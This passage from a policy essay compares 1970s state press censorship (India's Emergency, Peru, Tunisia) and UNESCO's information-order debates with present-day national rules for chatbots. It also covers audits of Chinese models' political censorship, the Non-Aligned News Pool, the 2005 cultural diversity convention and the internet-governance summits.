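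Fear can distort survey answers, and it could also distort the votes of a citizens' assembly in Bangkok. Liu and colleagues found low scores for several countries that restrict information, such as Myanmar. The models may have foreign values or may have seen too little Burmese text. But a home-made model that scored higher might only have learned to repeat people's cautious answers.

These tests don't measure whether a model repeats its government's line. Researchers examine that separately by asking about subjects that a state wants to suppress. Qwen did well on Chinese exam questions and came closer than DeepSeek to Chinese people's reported values, but neither result shows how it answers a question about the Communist Party. Similarly, an exam could test the knowledge of Humain's Arabic chatbot and a survey could roughly test its values, but neither would show how it answers a Saudi who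 asks whether the crown prince should have so much power.

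## Does national control of content become censorship?

In the 1970s, Western editors predicted that governments with authority over content would use it to protect themselves. Their best evidence was India, which became a leading advocate of the new information order while censoring its own press.

### India under the Emergency

On 12 June 1975 a high court judge ruled that Indira Gandhi had misused government machinery in her 1971 election campaign, and barred her from elected office for six years. She stayed in power while she appealed. On 25 June the president declared a state of emergency at her request, which lasted 21 months.

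The Press Information Bureau's *The Emergency in India* (2025), an official chronology, describes how the censorship worked. Officials cut the power to newspaper offices in Delhi in the first days. From 26 June, editors had to get clearance for news, editorials and photographs. Censors also controlled what newspapers could print about parliament and the courts, and the government classed newspapers as "friendly", "neutral" or "hostile". Today's Indian government includes political heirs of people Gandhi jailed, so it has reason to dwell on the subject, but the chronology draws on a judicial inquiry held after her defeat. The Week's *Censorship arrests merger of news agencies tools to control media during Emergency* (2025) cites government data showing that more than 200 journalists were imprisoned.

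Foreign reporters in India had to sign censorship agreements. Chaudhuri (2018) writes in *Emergency, From the Outside* that by the third week of July the correspondents of the BBC, *Newsweek*, the *New York Times* and two London newspapers had left, some because the government expelled them and others because they refused to sign. Many went on covering the country from Thailand or Pakistan.

A year later, the Non-Aligned information ministers met in New Delhi. That month an Indian spokesman complained that the country received 180,000 words of foreign news a day, while the agencies sent out only 1,500 words about India. *Mutual admiration or news?* (1976), an editorial in New Zealand's *The Press*, found the complaint nearly laughable coming from a government that had driven out nearly all Western correspondents. The complaint had a basis, since the imbalance predated the Emergency, but Gandhi's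 government had made the problem worse. The editorial also reported that Indian censors had just banned newspapers from publishing a high court judgment against the censorship.

Yugoslav archives suggest that the Emergency and India's advocacy were connected. According to *The Creation of the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool*, the Press Trust of India, the country's main news agency, stayed out of the pool when it opened in January 1975, and the government had to send its news items through the embassy in Belgrade. India took a much more active interest around the time Gandhi declared the Emergency. It proposed that government representatives or a board of directors should manage the pool, and insisted on a meeting of ministers, although Yugoslavia and Tunisia had wanted a meeting of news agencies.

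In February 1976 India's government merged the Press Trust and three other news agencies into Samachar. Common Cause's *Muzzling of the Indian Press* describes Samachar as strictly controlled, with the government's information bureau monitoring its bulletins. That summer India became chair of the pool's coordinating committee. Nothing shows that ministers merged the agencies in order to join the pool, but the merger did eliminate an agency that had been able to stay independent.

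In *The Non-Aligned News Pool*, a 1978 article for the *Times of India*, Girilal Jain argued that the pool's central purpose was to "prettify" dictatorial regimes. He recalled that Indira Gandhi's special envoy had wanted Samachar's correspondents abroad to promote India's image and to be paid more than ambassadors.

Jain was writing against a different government. Voters had removed Gandhi in March 1977, and her successors broke up Samachar but stayed in the pool. In the upper house of parliament, the information minister, L. K. Advani, recalled his hope that each of the four revived agencies would take part (Rajya Sabha, 1979). Gandhi had jailed Advani, so he had little reason to want her censorship back. George Verghese lost his post as editor of the *Hindustan Times* in 1975 after criticising her government, and he also kept supporting the new order. So Indians could want a fairer flow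 of news without wanting censorship.

Jain's objection to the pool still had merit, because most of the pool's members lacked a free press. Time described the pool's output as "lightly edited government press releases". A free Indian agency that joined would mostly have received other governments' announcements.

A court ruling and street protests in India led to the Emergency, and none of Indira Gandhi's measures needed UNESCO's approval. This contradicts the simplest version of the editors' fear, but the case supports a narrower version, that a censoring government will find a campaign for national control useful, both to explain bad coverage and to distribute its own news.

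The free flow of news also did Indians some good. Chaudhuri's archival research connects pressure from the foreign press, which Gandhi accused of misrepresenting Indians, with her decision in January 1977 to call an election. The American and British governments exerted almost no pressure, and Britain authorised a £115 million grant in early 1976.

### Peru and Tunisia

Peru's military government seized the country's main newspapers on 27 July 1974. Time's *Peru an emerging caudillo* describes police with submachine guns pulling front and editorial pages off the presses. A few weeks earlier, the government had closed the weekly magazine *Caretas* because, according to President Juan Velasco, it had called the government paranoid.

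Velasco presented this as a transfer of the papers to independent organisations representing broad sectors of Peruvian society, as *Society, Politics, and the Press* (1979) explains. That resembled the case for public control, and many Peruvians had good reason to resent newspapers owned by a few rich families. But the transfer was to take two years, and in the meantime the government appointed the directors. In March 1976, four months before the organisations were due to choose their own directors, Velasco's successor dismissed those of the seven main Lima papers without explanation, The Press reported in *Peruvian press move* (1976). An elected president returned the papers to their former owners in 1980.

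Tunisia's case is less dramatic. Mustapha Masmoudi, who wanted the world to treat information as a social good, became information minister in September 1974. His government issued a press code in April 1975, and the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) judges half of its articles repressive in *Legal framework*. The state also held a monopoly on radio and television for decades. Masmoudi may not have written the code, but his argument for the rights of communities did not protect Tunisian journalists who disagreed with the government.

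### Policy without censorship

Advocates of the new order insisted that a national communication policy need not control content, and their best attempt to separate the two came in Latin America. Quirós and Segovia (1996), in *La Conferencia de San José de Costa Rica (1976)*, trace this attempt to a 1974 meeting in Bogotá, where UNESCO gathered 17 specialists from 14 countries. Luis Ramiro Beltrán defined such a policy as a lasting and explicit set of principles to guide communication institutions.

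Beltrán saw that ministers might misuse a national communication policy. He proposed that autonomous national councils of owners, journalists and officials should write and apply it, while governments would encourage, support and arbitrate. The Inter American Press Association, which represented newspaper owners, told its members that UNESCO planned to put information under state control. Quirós and Segovia, who are openly hostile to the owners, complain that the association never mentioned the councils. UNESCO gave way and withdrew the Bogotá document.

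In July 1976, governments at a UNESCO conference in San José, Costa Rica, recommended national councils but also recognised each state's power to write its own policy. The recognised models ranged from state initiative alone to private enterprise alone. A dictator could therefore choose the state model and say he was following UNESCO's advice.

The governments' positions at San José support Beltrán's distinction, because a government's view of communication policy was a poor guide to whether it censored. Costa Rica and Venezuela, which had elected governments and private newspapers, backed communication policies. Uruguay, where the armed forces held power and censored the press, sided with the newspaper owners.

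Quirós and Segovia argue that UNESCO could not have sorted its members into democracies and dictatorships. That is true, but the councils were left with no guarantee of independence. Communication policy was distinct from censorship, and in practice an elected government, a working court or a press able to complain kept one from becoming the other. Peru had a promise of social ownership but none of these safeguards.

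### What China and Vietnam require of chatbots

Chinese rules on AI apply to content directly, so Beltrán's distinction does not arise. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services open to the public in mainland China and leave out research and in-house use. A provider's main duties are as follows:

1. Its service must uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the national image or undermines social stability, nor content that promotes violence, obscenity or ethnic hatred.
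2. It must train its models on data from lawful sources. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) interprets this as excluding material that the authorities have censored.
3. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.
4. When it finds unlawful output, it must stop and delete it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities.

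These duties cover almost every stage at which a model acquires its values, from the bulk training text to the output filter. A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical requirements for them. A provider needed a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and two banks of at least 500 test questions each. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions in one bank and no more than 5% of those in the other, which included questions on China's political system, history and heroes. A company therefore could not meet the standard by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. It had to train the chatbot to discuss the Communist Party acceptably.

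Some of the banned content, such as incitement to ethnic hatred, is also illegal in many democracies. The rules differ from democratic laws in banning vague offences, such as harming the national image, and in who interprets them. The Cyberspace Administration, which led the drafting, is also the main internet censor, so a company would be unwise to test the limits.

Chinese writers defend their country's control of AI content with the same premise that advocates of national control use elsewhere. *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American institute critical of Beijing, quotes a 2023 *People's Daily* article arguing that technology is never neutral and that AI products "have a stance". That is probably true of every chatbot. The Chinese authorities conclude that only their own stance is safe, but a critic of Silicon Valley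 might conclude that people need several stances.

China also applies the principle abroad. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asked companies that supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws. Such a rule is unobjectionable in most trades, but for chatbots it means that a Chinese supplier should follow Thai law on the monarchy in Thailand, as it follows Chinese law on the Party at home.

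Vietnam relies more on laws that predate chatbots. Its penal code punishes spreading information against the state with five to twenty years in prison, and the AI law passed in December 2025 includes respect for "Vietnamese cultural values" among its principles. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, by researchers at Freedom House, concludes that chatbots in both countries must follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics, whether a foreign or a domestic firm developed them. A company can easily respect Vietnamese cooking, poetry and family customs, but the cultural values principle becomes a problem when officials treat one-party rule as part of the culture.

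### Traditional values and the Thai monarchy

In June 2025 the Russian and Belarusian governments launched a joint plan for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values". President Vladimir Putin decreed Russia's official list of such values in 2022. It includes patriotism and the strong family, but also human dignity, rights and freedoms, mercy and justice. A chatbot could follow this list and still condemn the invasion of Ukraine as unmerciful and unjust. Its developers in Moscow would then risk prosecution under 2022 laws that punish "false information" about the army with up to fifteen years in prison.

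The wording of a value target therefore reveals less about censorship than the laws around it do. Just Security notes that Russia has restricted many foreign social media and messaging services, and that Belarus blocked all websites hosted abroad before its January 2025 election. Neither government has explained publicly how it would train a model on traditional values. The plan may produce little, but any model that results will serve people who have fewer and fewer foreign sources to check its answers against.

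Thailand seems to have no comparable rules for chatbots. In early 2025, its National Science and Technology Development Agency released Pathumma, a model meant to understand Thai context and culture, and published the weights. A subsidiary of Nvidia has since helped fund further work on Thai models. Because most leading models were trained on far more English than Thai, a public agency has good reason to fund this work.

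The law on the monarchy still applies to whatever the agency publishes, and Thailand's computer crime law can also punish service providers who knowingly allow illegal content. An engineer in Bangkok who trains a model to lay out the case for a republic is taking a personal risk, and would know this without being told. Just Security predicts that developers who comply with government pressure will build such restrictions into their models, but nobody appears to have published a test of how Pathumma answers a student who asks whether Thailand should keep its king.

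### What DeepSeek knew about strikes

Researchers have tested Chinese models far more thoroughly. People who try DeepSeek, China's best-known chatbot, often ask about the Tiananmen massacre or Xi Jinping. Kris Li pointed out in a commentary for Harvard's Kennedy School that these users tend to miss its silence on current worker protests. Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes a media research lab's test of this subject in November 2025.

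The researchers compared DeepSeek with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on five situations that Chinese workers face:

- learning about basic rights in an electronics factory in Guangdong;
- challenging "996" overtime, from nine to nine, six days a week, at technology companies in Hangzhou;
- organising collective action at work;
- understanding the Jasic case of 2018, in which the authorities arrested workers who had tried to form an independent union;
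- coordinating a protest by delivery drivers over WeChat.

When the researchers asked directly about strikes or independent unions, DeepSeek began to answer, then replaced its answer with an apology. When they reworded their questions, it gave detailed advice on finding allies, agreeing on demands, choosing representatives and preparing for retaliation. When they asked about overtime, it included the addresses and telephone numbers of local labour offices without being asked for them. But they could not get some information however they worded the question, and the same question could produce different results each time.

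An answer that vanishes from the screen suggests an output filter, which does not change what the model has learned. But when the researchers criticised the official trade union federation, DeepSeek replied that the federation stood firmly with the working class. That reply looks more like the result of training, and a worker would find it harder to recognise as censorship because nothing disappears.

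The American chatbots answered freely but knew less. ChatGPT recommended two organisations, but one had closed years earlier and the other operated from abroad. Contacting them could have attracted police attention. Gemini accurately explained why the state had suppressed the Jasic workers, but it kept advising people to consult a labour lawyer, which few of them could get.

This was a small test of three chatbots, with no scores and with examples that the researchers selected. It gives some support to both sides of the sovereignty debate. Advocates of national models can point out that the Chinese chatbot gave the best answers about Chinese factories. Their opponents can answer that workers could get those answers only if they had time to experiment, and that each failed attempt might leave a record of what they wanted to know.

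The result also suggests that China's rule on lawful training data had not been fully effective. If DeepSeek's developers had removed everything the authorities censor, the model should have known little about independent organising. Applying the rule more strictly would be worse for workers, because they could not get information by rewording their questions if the model had never learned it.

### Audits across countries

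In a larger audit, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Because all the questions were about China, the study does not show how American models handle politically awkward questions about the United States.

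In 2025, Sander Noels and colleagues at Ghent University in Belgium ran a broader test, asking 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about a wide range of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They separated "hard" censorship, such as a refusal or error message, from "soft" censorship, in which the model answers but omits or plays down something important. They found some of both among models from every region, mostly aimed at the provider's domestic audience. However, an omission by an American company differs from one that a state requires under threat of punishment.

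Suppression can also reach people outside the country that ordered it. For RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, researchers asked DeepSeek, Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen the same questions in simplified Chinese, with each account's location set to New York. They concluded that state propaganda and censorship are built into these chatbots. Chinese speakers in New York may therefore receive answers that comply with Chinese law, even though they are not subject to it.

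The same can happen to people who have no connection with China. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, part of its report for 2026, warns that DeepSeek conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when it discusses Estonia's security. The service is not a neutral judge of a rival power's products, so this claim needs independent confirmation, but it is consistent with the academic audits.

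### National programmes without a party line

Several governments have paid for national AI without dictating its political content. Brazil announced a $4 billion plan in 2024, a quarter of it for state-owned technology companies, and Just Security reports that civil society groups have pressed for safeguards on fundamental rights. South Korea gave its five competing teams computing power and staff. Neither programme appears to set rules for how models discuss the president. Ordinary law can still limit what models say about some subjects. South Korea's National Security Act, for example, punishes praise of North Korea with up to seven years in prison.

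Switzerland's programme comes closest to aligning a model with national values. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, along with its weights and training recipe. For contested questions, the developers used a published "Swiss AI Charter" that draws on Swiss habits such as neutrality and consensus-seeking. Swiss citizens can read the charter, criticise it and use another model if they disagree.

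India shows that a democracy can be tempted to go further. In early 2024 a minister said Google's Gemini had broken Indian law with its answer to a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. On 1 March the technology ministry told companies to get the government's permission before releasing untested models. Start-ups and lawyers protested, and the ministry dropped the demand two weeks later. Editors who protested against censorship in 1975 had no such success, and risked having their electricity cut off or being jailed.

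Indian language technology has meanwhile given people more information about their government. Jugalbandi, a chatbot launched in 2023, lets villagers ask by text or voice, in their own language, which public benefits they can claim. It combined translation models from an Indian research centre with a model from OpenAI, and at first covered ten languages and 171 government programmes. It did not require control over other chatbots' answers.

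### Telling protection from censorship

States can regulate culture without silencing anyone. Since 1996 French law has required radio stations to fill a large share of their music programming, 40% in the standard case, with songs in French. The rule is public, station owners can challenge it in court, and listeners who prefer American songs can still find them easily. The Indian censors' ban on the court judgment against them fails on all three points. The contrast suggests asking whether any national control over a model's answers is public, whether it can be challenged in court, and whether users can still find what it restricts.

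Users can't always tell when a model has left something out. DeepSeek's vanishing answers at least showed that something was missing, though not why, but its praise for the official trade unions gave no sign that anything had been left out. The notices OpenAI has promised in its localised products would not expose this kind of slant either, and users of the reported Emirati version of ChatGPT would face the same problem if it followed the monarchy's line. Governments should therefore publish the instructions their models follow, as well as notices of removed content.

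A national model does much less harm if other models stay legal, so that people can compare them. In 1976 Indians could still learn something from foreign newspapers and broadcasts about what their own press could not report. By this standard, the American rules on "woke" AI are tolerable as long as they apply only to what federal agencies buy.

**Can courts and critics object?** Disclosing content rules is of little use if complaining about them is a crime. Germany restricts content by banning Holocaust denial, but the offence is narrow, independent courts apply it, and Germans may publicly argue for its repeal. China's 2023 measures let users report a chatbot for breaking the rules, but this does not help a user who thinks it follows them too strictly.

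Supporters of stronger control can object that these tests favour the strong. If ChatGPT stays legal and works better, most people will use it, and the national model will have protected nothing. This is a serious problem for small languages, but a government can respond by paying for better local data, using the national model in its own services or requiring foreign companies to support the language. Banning a rival would bring the national model more users but would not improve its Thai or Burmese.

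China's public chatbots and Thailand's Pathumma both come from governments that punish some political speech, but they differ on two of the three questions.

| Question | Public chatbots in China | Pathumma in Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Do users learn what someone has left out? | Seldom; they may see a refusal, but not the rule behind it | Unknown on the monarchy |
| Do other models stay legal? | Only those that follow the same content rules; the authorities can block foreign services that do not | Yes; Thais can use ChatGPT and Gemini, and anyone can retrain Pathumma |
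| Can courts and critics object? | Not effectively | On many subjects, but hardly on the monarchy |

China's controls amount to censorship on every count, even though some of them also protect people from incitement and fraud. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, and in 2025 the American company Perplexity used them to make a version that answers questions on about 300 censored topics. That version helped users abroad much more than it helped a factory worker in Guangdong, who is more likely to have the official app.

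In Thailand, teaching a model the country's history, manners and royal vocabulary protects its culture, but the law on the monarchy imposes censorship, as it did long before chatbots existed. The courts have not curbed that law. In January 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Move Forward Party, which had won the most seats in the 2023 election, had tried to overthrow the constitutional order by campaigning to amend the law. Seven months later the court dissolved the party.

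For now, a student in Bangkok who gets an evasive answer from Pathumma can ask a foreign chatbot instead, though repeating its answer in public could be dangerous. If the education ministry made Pathumma the only tutor in Thai schools, or required foreign chatbots to follow the same rules as Thai newspapers when discussing the king, the student would lose that option without any change in what Pathumma has learned about Thai culture.

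## What the dispute and the withdrawals changed

Governments can control information at home without UNESCO's permission, as Indira Gandhi's censors did and China's regulators do now. Any effect of the information order should therefore appear between countries, in who could broadcast to whom, who paid for newsrooms and whose news crossed borders. Its advocates made demands on all three points and got much less than they asked for, although some of what they wanted came later in ways nobody at UNESCO had planned.

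### Satellites and consent

In the early 1970s, engineers expected that satellites would soon beam television straight to household aerials, bypassing ground stations that governments could control. In November 1972, the UN General Assembly voted 102 to 1 to start work on rules for such broadcasts, with only the United States opposed. Six days later, UNESCO's General Conference declared that states should reach "prior agreement" before broadcasting this way to people in other countries.

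The first large trial of direct satellite broadcasting had the receiving government's full consent. From August 1975 NASA lent India a satellite for a year, and Indian broadcasters used it to send their own programmes on farming, health and family planning to about 2,400 villages. Governments were worried that a foreign company or state would choose the programmes and broadcast them without the receiving country's consent.

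Most developing countries wanted a binding rule that such broadcasts needed consent. After ten years of talks they gave up on consensus, and in December 1982 the General Assembly adopted principles by 107 votes to 13. Under these, a state planning a service must notify the countries that would receive it and consult any that ask. Cong reads this as a retreat from the 1972 wording. Another clause ties such services to "agreements and/or arrangements" under telecommunications rules, which leaves lawyers some room to disagree about whether consent is required. The disagreement had little practical effect, because the principles were not binding and the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan had all voted against them.

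Advocates did better at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that allocates radio frequencies. It already required satellite broadcasters to limit, as far as was technically possible, the signal that spilled into other countries without their agreement. In 1977 it gave each country in Europe, Africa and Asia its own channels and orbital positions, with beams drawn roughly to fit national territory. These binding rules came close to requiring prior consent, and Western governments accepted them as a way to prevent interference.

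Broadcasters found a way around the rules. In 1991 STAR TV, a Hong Kong company, began transmitting on a satellite built mainly for telephone and data traffic, which the 1977 plan did not cover. Its signal reached from the Middle East to Japan. In Indian cities, small businessmen put up dishes and ran cables to their neighbours' flats, and the government's television monopoly was over before parliament passed a law on cable in 1995. A right to consent or to be consulted would have been little use unless the government had been willing to use the police against thousands of rooftop dishes.

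The second satellite dispute was about images of the ground. Argentina and Brazil claimed sovereignty over data about their resources. If accepted, this claim would have let them stop an American satellite operator from selling images of their mineral deposits. The principles that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1986 give them no veto. A photographed country may buy the data on the same terms as anyone else, at a reasonable price, and may ask for consultations.

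Brazil got more from building its own capacity. Its space institute has used satellite images since 1988 to measure how much of the Amazon rainforest loggers and ranchers clear each year. In 1999 Brazil and China launched a satellite together, and Brazil later gave the images away. The US government made its archive of satellite images free in 2008. Free images ease Cees Hamelink's worry that foreign firms would know more about a country than its own ministries do, but only for countries with people trained to interpret them.

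### Money for newsrooms and transmitters

Western governments had offered equipment and training instead of rules for the press, and the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC) was supposed to deliver that aid. M'Bow acknowledged in UNESCO's *Rapport intérimaire du Directeur général de l'Organisation des Nations Unies pour l'éducation* (1981) that the process began with an American proposal, which the General Conference accepted unanimously in 1978. Delegates set up the programme at Belgrade in 1980. Their resolution asked M'Bow to find $1.75 million in UNESCO's ordinary budget to start it, and all other funding depended on voluntary gifts.

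African governments expected a good deal from the programme. The Organisation of African Unity's 1981 resolution *CM/Res.896 (XXXVII)* gave it unreserved support, on the ground that the gap in communications between Africa and the rest of the world was especially wide.

M'Bow appealed to governments for money in June 1981 and again in July 1982. By the end of that month they had pledged about $3.36 million and paid about $1.18 million, according to his report to the UN General Assembly. The programme's 35-state council met at Acapulco in January 1982 and adopted a budget of $910,000 for the year, with $741,000 of it for projects. It approved fourteen projects, an average of about $53,000 each from this budget, including a pan-African news agency, a training centre for Arab broadcasters and a news service for Latin America. Some projects also had money from other UN funds, and some governments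 offered training places or equipment instead of cash.

Donors had reasons to hold back from the common fund. A government that gave equipment directly could choose the recipient and get the credit, while a council of 35 states decided where gifts to the fund went. At Acapulco some delegates insisted that donors attach no conditions. This was a reasonable demand for poor countries to make, but it made the fund less attractive to the governments that could finance it.

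*The International Programme for the Development of Communication*, a 1992 article, concludes that the programme soon fell short of expectations and that governments had largely ignored it since the mid-1980s. The programme survived as a small fund for training, broadcasting and regional agencies. UNESCO puts its total funding since 1980 at about $120 million for some 2,000 projects, or roughly $3 million a year for the whole developing world. In 1984, the annual US dues to UNESCO were about fourteen times that amount.

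The programme also changed its purpose. Western editors had feared that an intergovernmental body for communication would supervise reporters on behalf of governments. Since 2008, however, the programme has asked governments to report what their courts have done about each journalist killed on their territory. The share that replied rose from 30% in 2013 to nearly three quarters by 2017, though the programme has no power to make them answer truthfully.

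### The News Agencies Pool

The Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool needed no Western consent and little Western money, so it was the best test of what the movement could do for itself. It began on 20 January 1975 with a statement by Sri Lanka's prime minister, Sirimavo Bandaranaike, followed the next day by one from Yugoslavia's president, Tito. Members sent their stories to a few larger agencies, such as Yugoslavia's Tanjug and those of Tunisia and Iraq, which translated and retransmitted them.

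*The Creation of the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool* reports that members exchanged about 8,000 words a day in 1975, 40,000 in 1983 and 120,000 in 1992, when the pool had 103 members. The four Western agencies sent out 33 million words a day in 1978. Even at its largest, the pool's output was less than half of one per cent of that.

The main problem was that editors did not want the pool's copy. Volume mattered less, since a newspaper can print only a few thousand words of foreign news a day. In the pool's first year, Yugoslav diplomats reported that newspapers in Libya and Egypt were reluctant to use the copy, and officials in Belgrade complained that their own press was no better. A handful of countries supplied most of the items, many of which repeated government announcements. A story that embarrassed a member state could cause a diplomatic incident, and members were often on bad terms.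 Arab governments wanted Egypt expelled after it made peace with Israel, and the dispute delayed the pool's second conference. During the war between Iran and Iraq, both countries' agencies used the pool for propaganda, according to doc.surf's *Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool*.

Tanjug had created the pool partly to extend its own reach, and it was a better agency than most of the others. Its correspondent in Vietnam was the first to report the fall of Saigon in 1975, and agencies around the world quoted him, according to *Ukinut Tanjug* ("Tanjug Abolished") in the Belgrade weekly *Vreme*. When Yugoslavia broke up, the pool lost the member that had done most of the work, and the pool stopped operating in the mid-1990s. In 2005 Malaysia's national agency revived the idea as a website.

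The pool probably helped the agencies that joined it. The MacBride commissioners credited it with cheaper transmission, more training and the founding of agencies in countries that had none. But it showed that a shortage of equipment was only one reason so little African and Asian news reached other countries. Editors elsewhere ran Tanjug's scoop from Saigon because they believed it, and most of the pool's members could not earn that trust while ministers approved their copy.

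### UNESCO after the exits

The United States had paid a quarter of members' contributions and Britain a little under 5%, so UNESCO lost nearly 30% of its income within a year. It cut programmes and hundreds of posts. The other Western governments stayed and so kept their votes on the Executive Board, which nominates the Director-General.

M'Bow sought a third term in 1987. Several Western governments hinted that they might leave UNESCO too if he won. M'Bow withdrew during the board's voting that October, after the Soviet bloc shifted its support to Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist and former education minister. Mayor took office in November.

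Delegates at the conference that elected Mayor still called for the new order as "an evolving and continuous process". Two years later, in November 1989, they adopted a different communication strategy with three aims. UNESCO would encourage the free flow of information within countries as well as between them, promote its wider and better balanced dissemination "without any obstacle to freedom of expression", and strengthen the media of developing countries. The words about balance came from the 1970s, but the condition about freedom of expression was new, so a minister could no longer use the text to argue that balance required control. Western editors cared most that the strategy mentioned the flow of information within countries, where governments did their censoring, and that its aims did not include the new order.

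The General Assembly was slower to drop the phrase. As late as 2004 it renewed a committee whose mandate still included promoting a new information order, although by then hardly anyone outside the committee was discussing one.

In April 1991 the UN and UNESCO gathered about sixty African journalists in Windhoek, the capital of newly independent Namibia. The journalists counted at least 17 journalists, editors and publishers in African prisons, and 48 killed because of their work since 1969. Their declaration called for a press independent of "governmental, political or economic control", and for an end to monopolies of any kind. The editors at Talloires would have welcomed the first demand and Herbert Schiller the second, although the monopolies these journalists knew best belonged to the state.

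UNESCO's members endorsed the declaration that autumn, and the UN later made its anniversary, 3 May, World Press Freedom Day. The declaration also led the IPDC to weigh a project's contribution to independent and pluralistic media as well as the applicant's need, which weakened the case of a ministry seeking a grant for its own mouthpiece.

The Windhoek Declaration mattered because African reporters wrote it. In the 1970s, African information ministers had spoken for African communication, and Western publishers had answered them. The reporters rejected their own governments' claim to speak for them, as Cushrow Irani had done for India at Talloires. In 2021, on the declaration's thirtieth anniversary, another conference in Windhoek called information a "public good" and asked technology companies to be more open about how their systems work. UNESCO's members endorsed that too. The 2021 conference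 revived Mustapha Masmoudi's idea of information as a social good, but without giving the state a role in deciding what the media should carry.

### Whether the walkout brought reform

Supporters of the American withdrawal can point out that UNESCO resisted reform while the United States was funding it and changed after the funding stopped. The threat of further departures helped end M'Bow's career at UNESCO, and the loss of money forced spending cuts that years of complaints had not.

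In 1992, GAO concluded that little management reform took place until Mayor's election in 1987, and its officials told Congress that no comprehensive process was under way "until after 1988" (GAO's testimony). The withdrawals therefore brought no general reform for about three years. The later reform depended on a new Director-General, and M'Bow's second term would have ended in 1987 anyway. Governments that had stayed in UNESCO voted to replace him. An American vote on the board would have helped them, but their own threats to leave would have been less believable without the American withdrawal.

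The change in communication policy owes even less to the exit. American negotiators had won most of the arguments about the press by 1982, while the United States was still a member. The 1989 strategy went further, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened censorship in the Soviet Union, whose government had proposed the harshest drafts, and the Berlin Wall opened while the delegates were meeting. UNESCO would probably have adopted something like the 1989 strategy even if the United States had stayed. The effect of the exit on management reform is less clear, but the shock to the budget probably made a difference.

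American officials disagreed about whether UNESCO had reformed. GAO found in 1993 that UNESCO had acted on eight of the twelve recommendations GAO had made a year earlier. The State Department complained that UNESCO under Mayor still gave large donors too little say over the budget, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Not the Time for the United States To Rejoin UNESCO*. The Congressional Research Service's *UNESCO Membership* reports that President Clinton wrote to Mayor in 1995 that UNESCO had made major progress on the problems that had led to the withdrawal, but that the United States could not afford to rejoin.

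Britain returned on 1 July 1997, two months after the Labour Party, which had promised to rejoin, won an election. The United States followed on 1 October 2003. Its official reason was that UNESCO had made progress in adopting reforms, as GAO noted that year. This was partly true, since Mayor's successor, Koichiro Matsuura of Japan, had sharply cut the number of senior posts. But George W. Bush announced the return in September 2002 in his speech asking the UN to act against Iraq, when he wanted to show that America took international organisations seriously. Both returns, like the American exit, depended at least as much on who governed at home as on what UNESCO had done. Singapore rejoined in 2007.

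### The convention of 2005

In October 2005, two years after the United States rejoined, UNESCO adopted a binding treaty on culture, something the advocates of the 1970s never managed. The Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions passed by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel voting against and four countries abstaining.

Canada and France led the campaign. Both subsidise films, music and books and set quotas for broadcasters, and they feared that trade agreements would one day make them stop. The convention confirms that states have a "sovereign right" to adopt such policies, because cultural goods carry identity and meaning as well as commercial value. Masmoudi had made nearly the same argument about information in the 1970s. Now that rich democracies were making the argument, almost every Western government supported it.

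The convention's drafters also avoided two of the old quarrels. They wrote about cultural expression, not news or journalists, and they barred anyone from using the convention to infringe human rights, including freedom of expression. American diplomats still argued that governments could use the text to keep out foreign films and ideas. Their fear had some basis, since many of the states that voted for the convention censored films.

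So far the convention has been too weak to do much harm or good. It leaves states' duties under other treaties unchanged, and its fund for poorer countries relies on voluntary contributions, as the IPDC does. In 2007 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization that China let only state-approved companies import foreign books, films and recordings. China cited UNESCO's texts on cultural diversity in its defense, but lost. The judges found that it could protect public morals without reserving the import business to its own companies. The United States had not challenged the censorship itself, so China kept the power to screen imports. More than 150 parties have joined the convention, but the United States has not.

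### The World Summit in Geneva and Tunis

The argument about who should govern communication moved to the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Campaigners for a right to communicate failed there, and governments spent more of their time on a new subject, the internet's address system. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, managed the system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve any change to the master list of top-level domains, such as .fr or .ir.

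China, Iran, Brazil and others wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. In 2005 the European Union also proposed giving governments a larger role, which left the Americans nearly alone. The Bush administration refused to give up its position, and members of Congress warned that repressive states would gain control of the internet. The summit's final text recognised that public policy on the internet is "the sovereign right of States" and left ICANN's status unchanged. It also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting of governments, companies and campaigners that cannot make binding decisions.

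This resembled the outcome at UNESCO. The majority obtained a principle and a meeting, and the United States kept control of the system. In 2016 the US Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN lapse, but oversight passed to a community of engineers, companies, governments and users, not to an intergovernmental body.

Funding again fell short. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed a Digital Solidarity Fund to pay for connections in poor countries. Rich governments preferred contributions to be voluntary, and the fund raised very little before closing within a few years.

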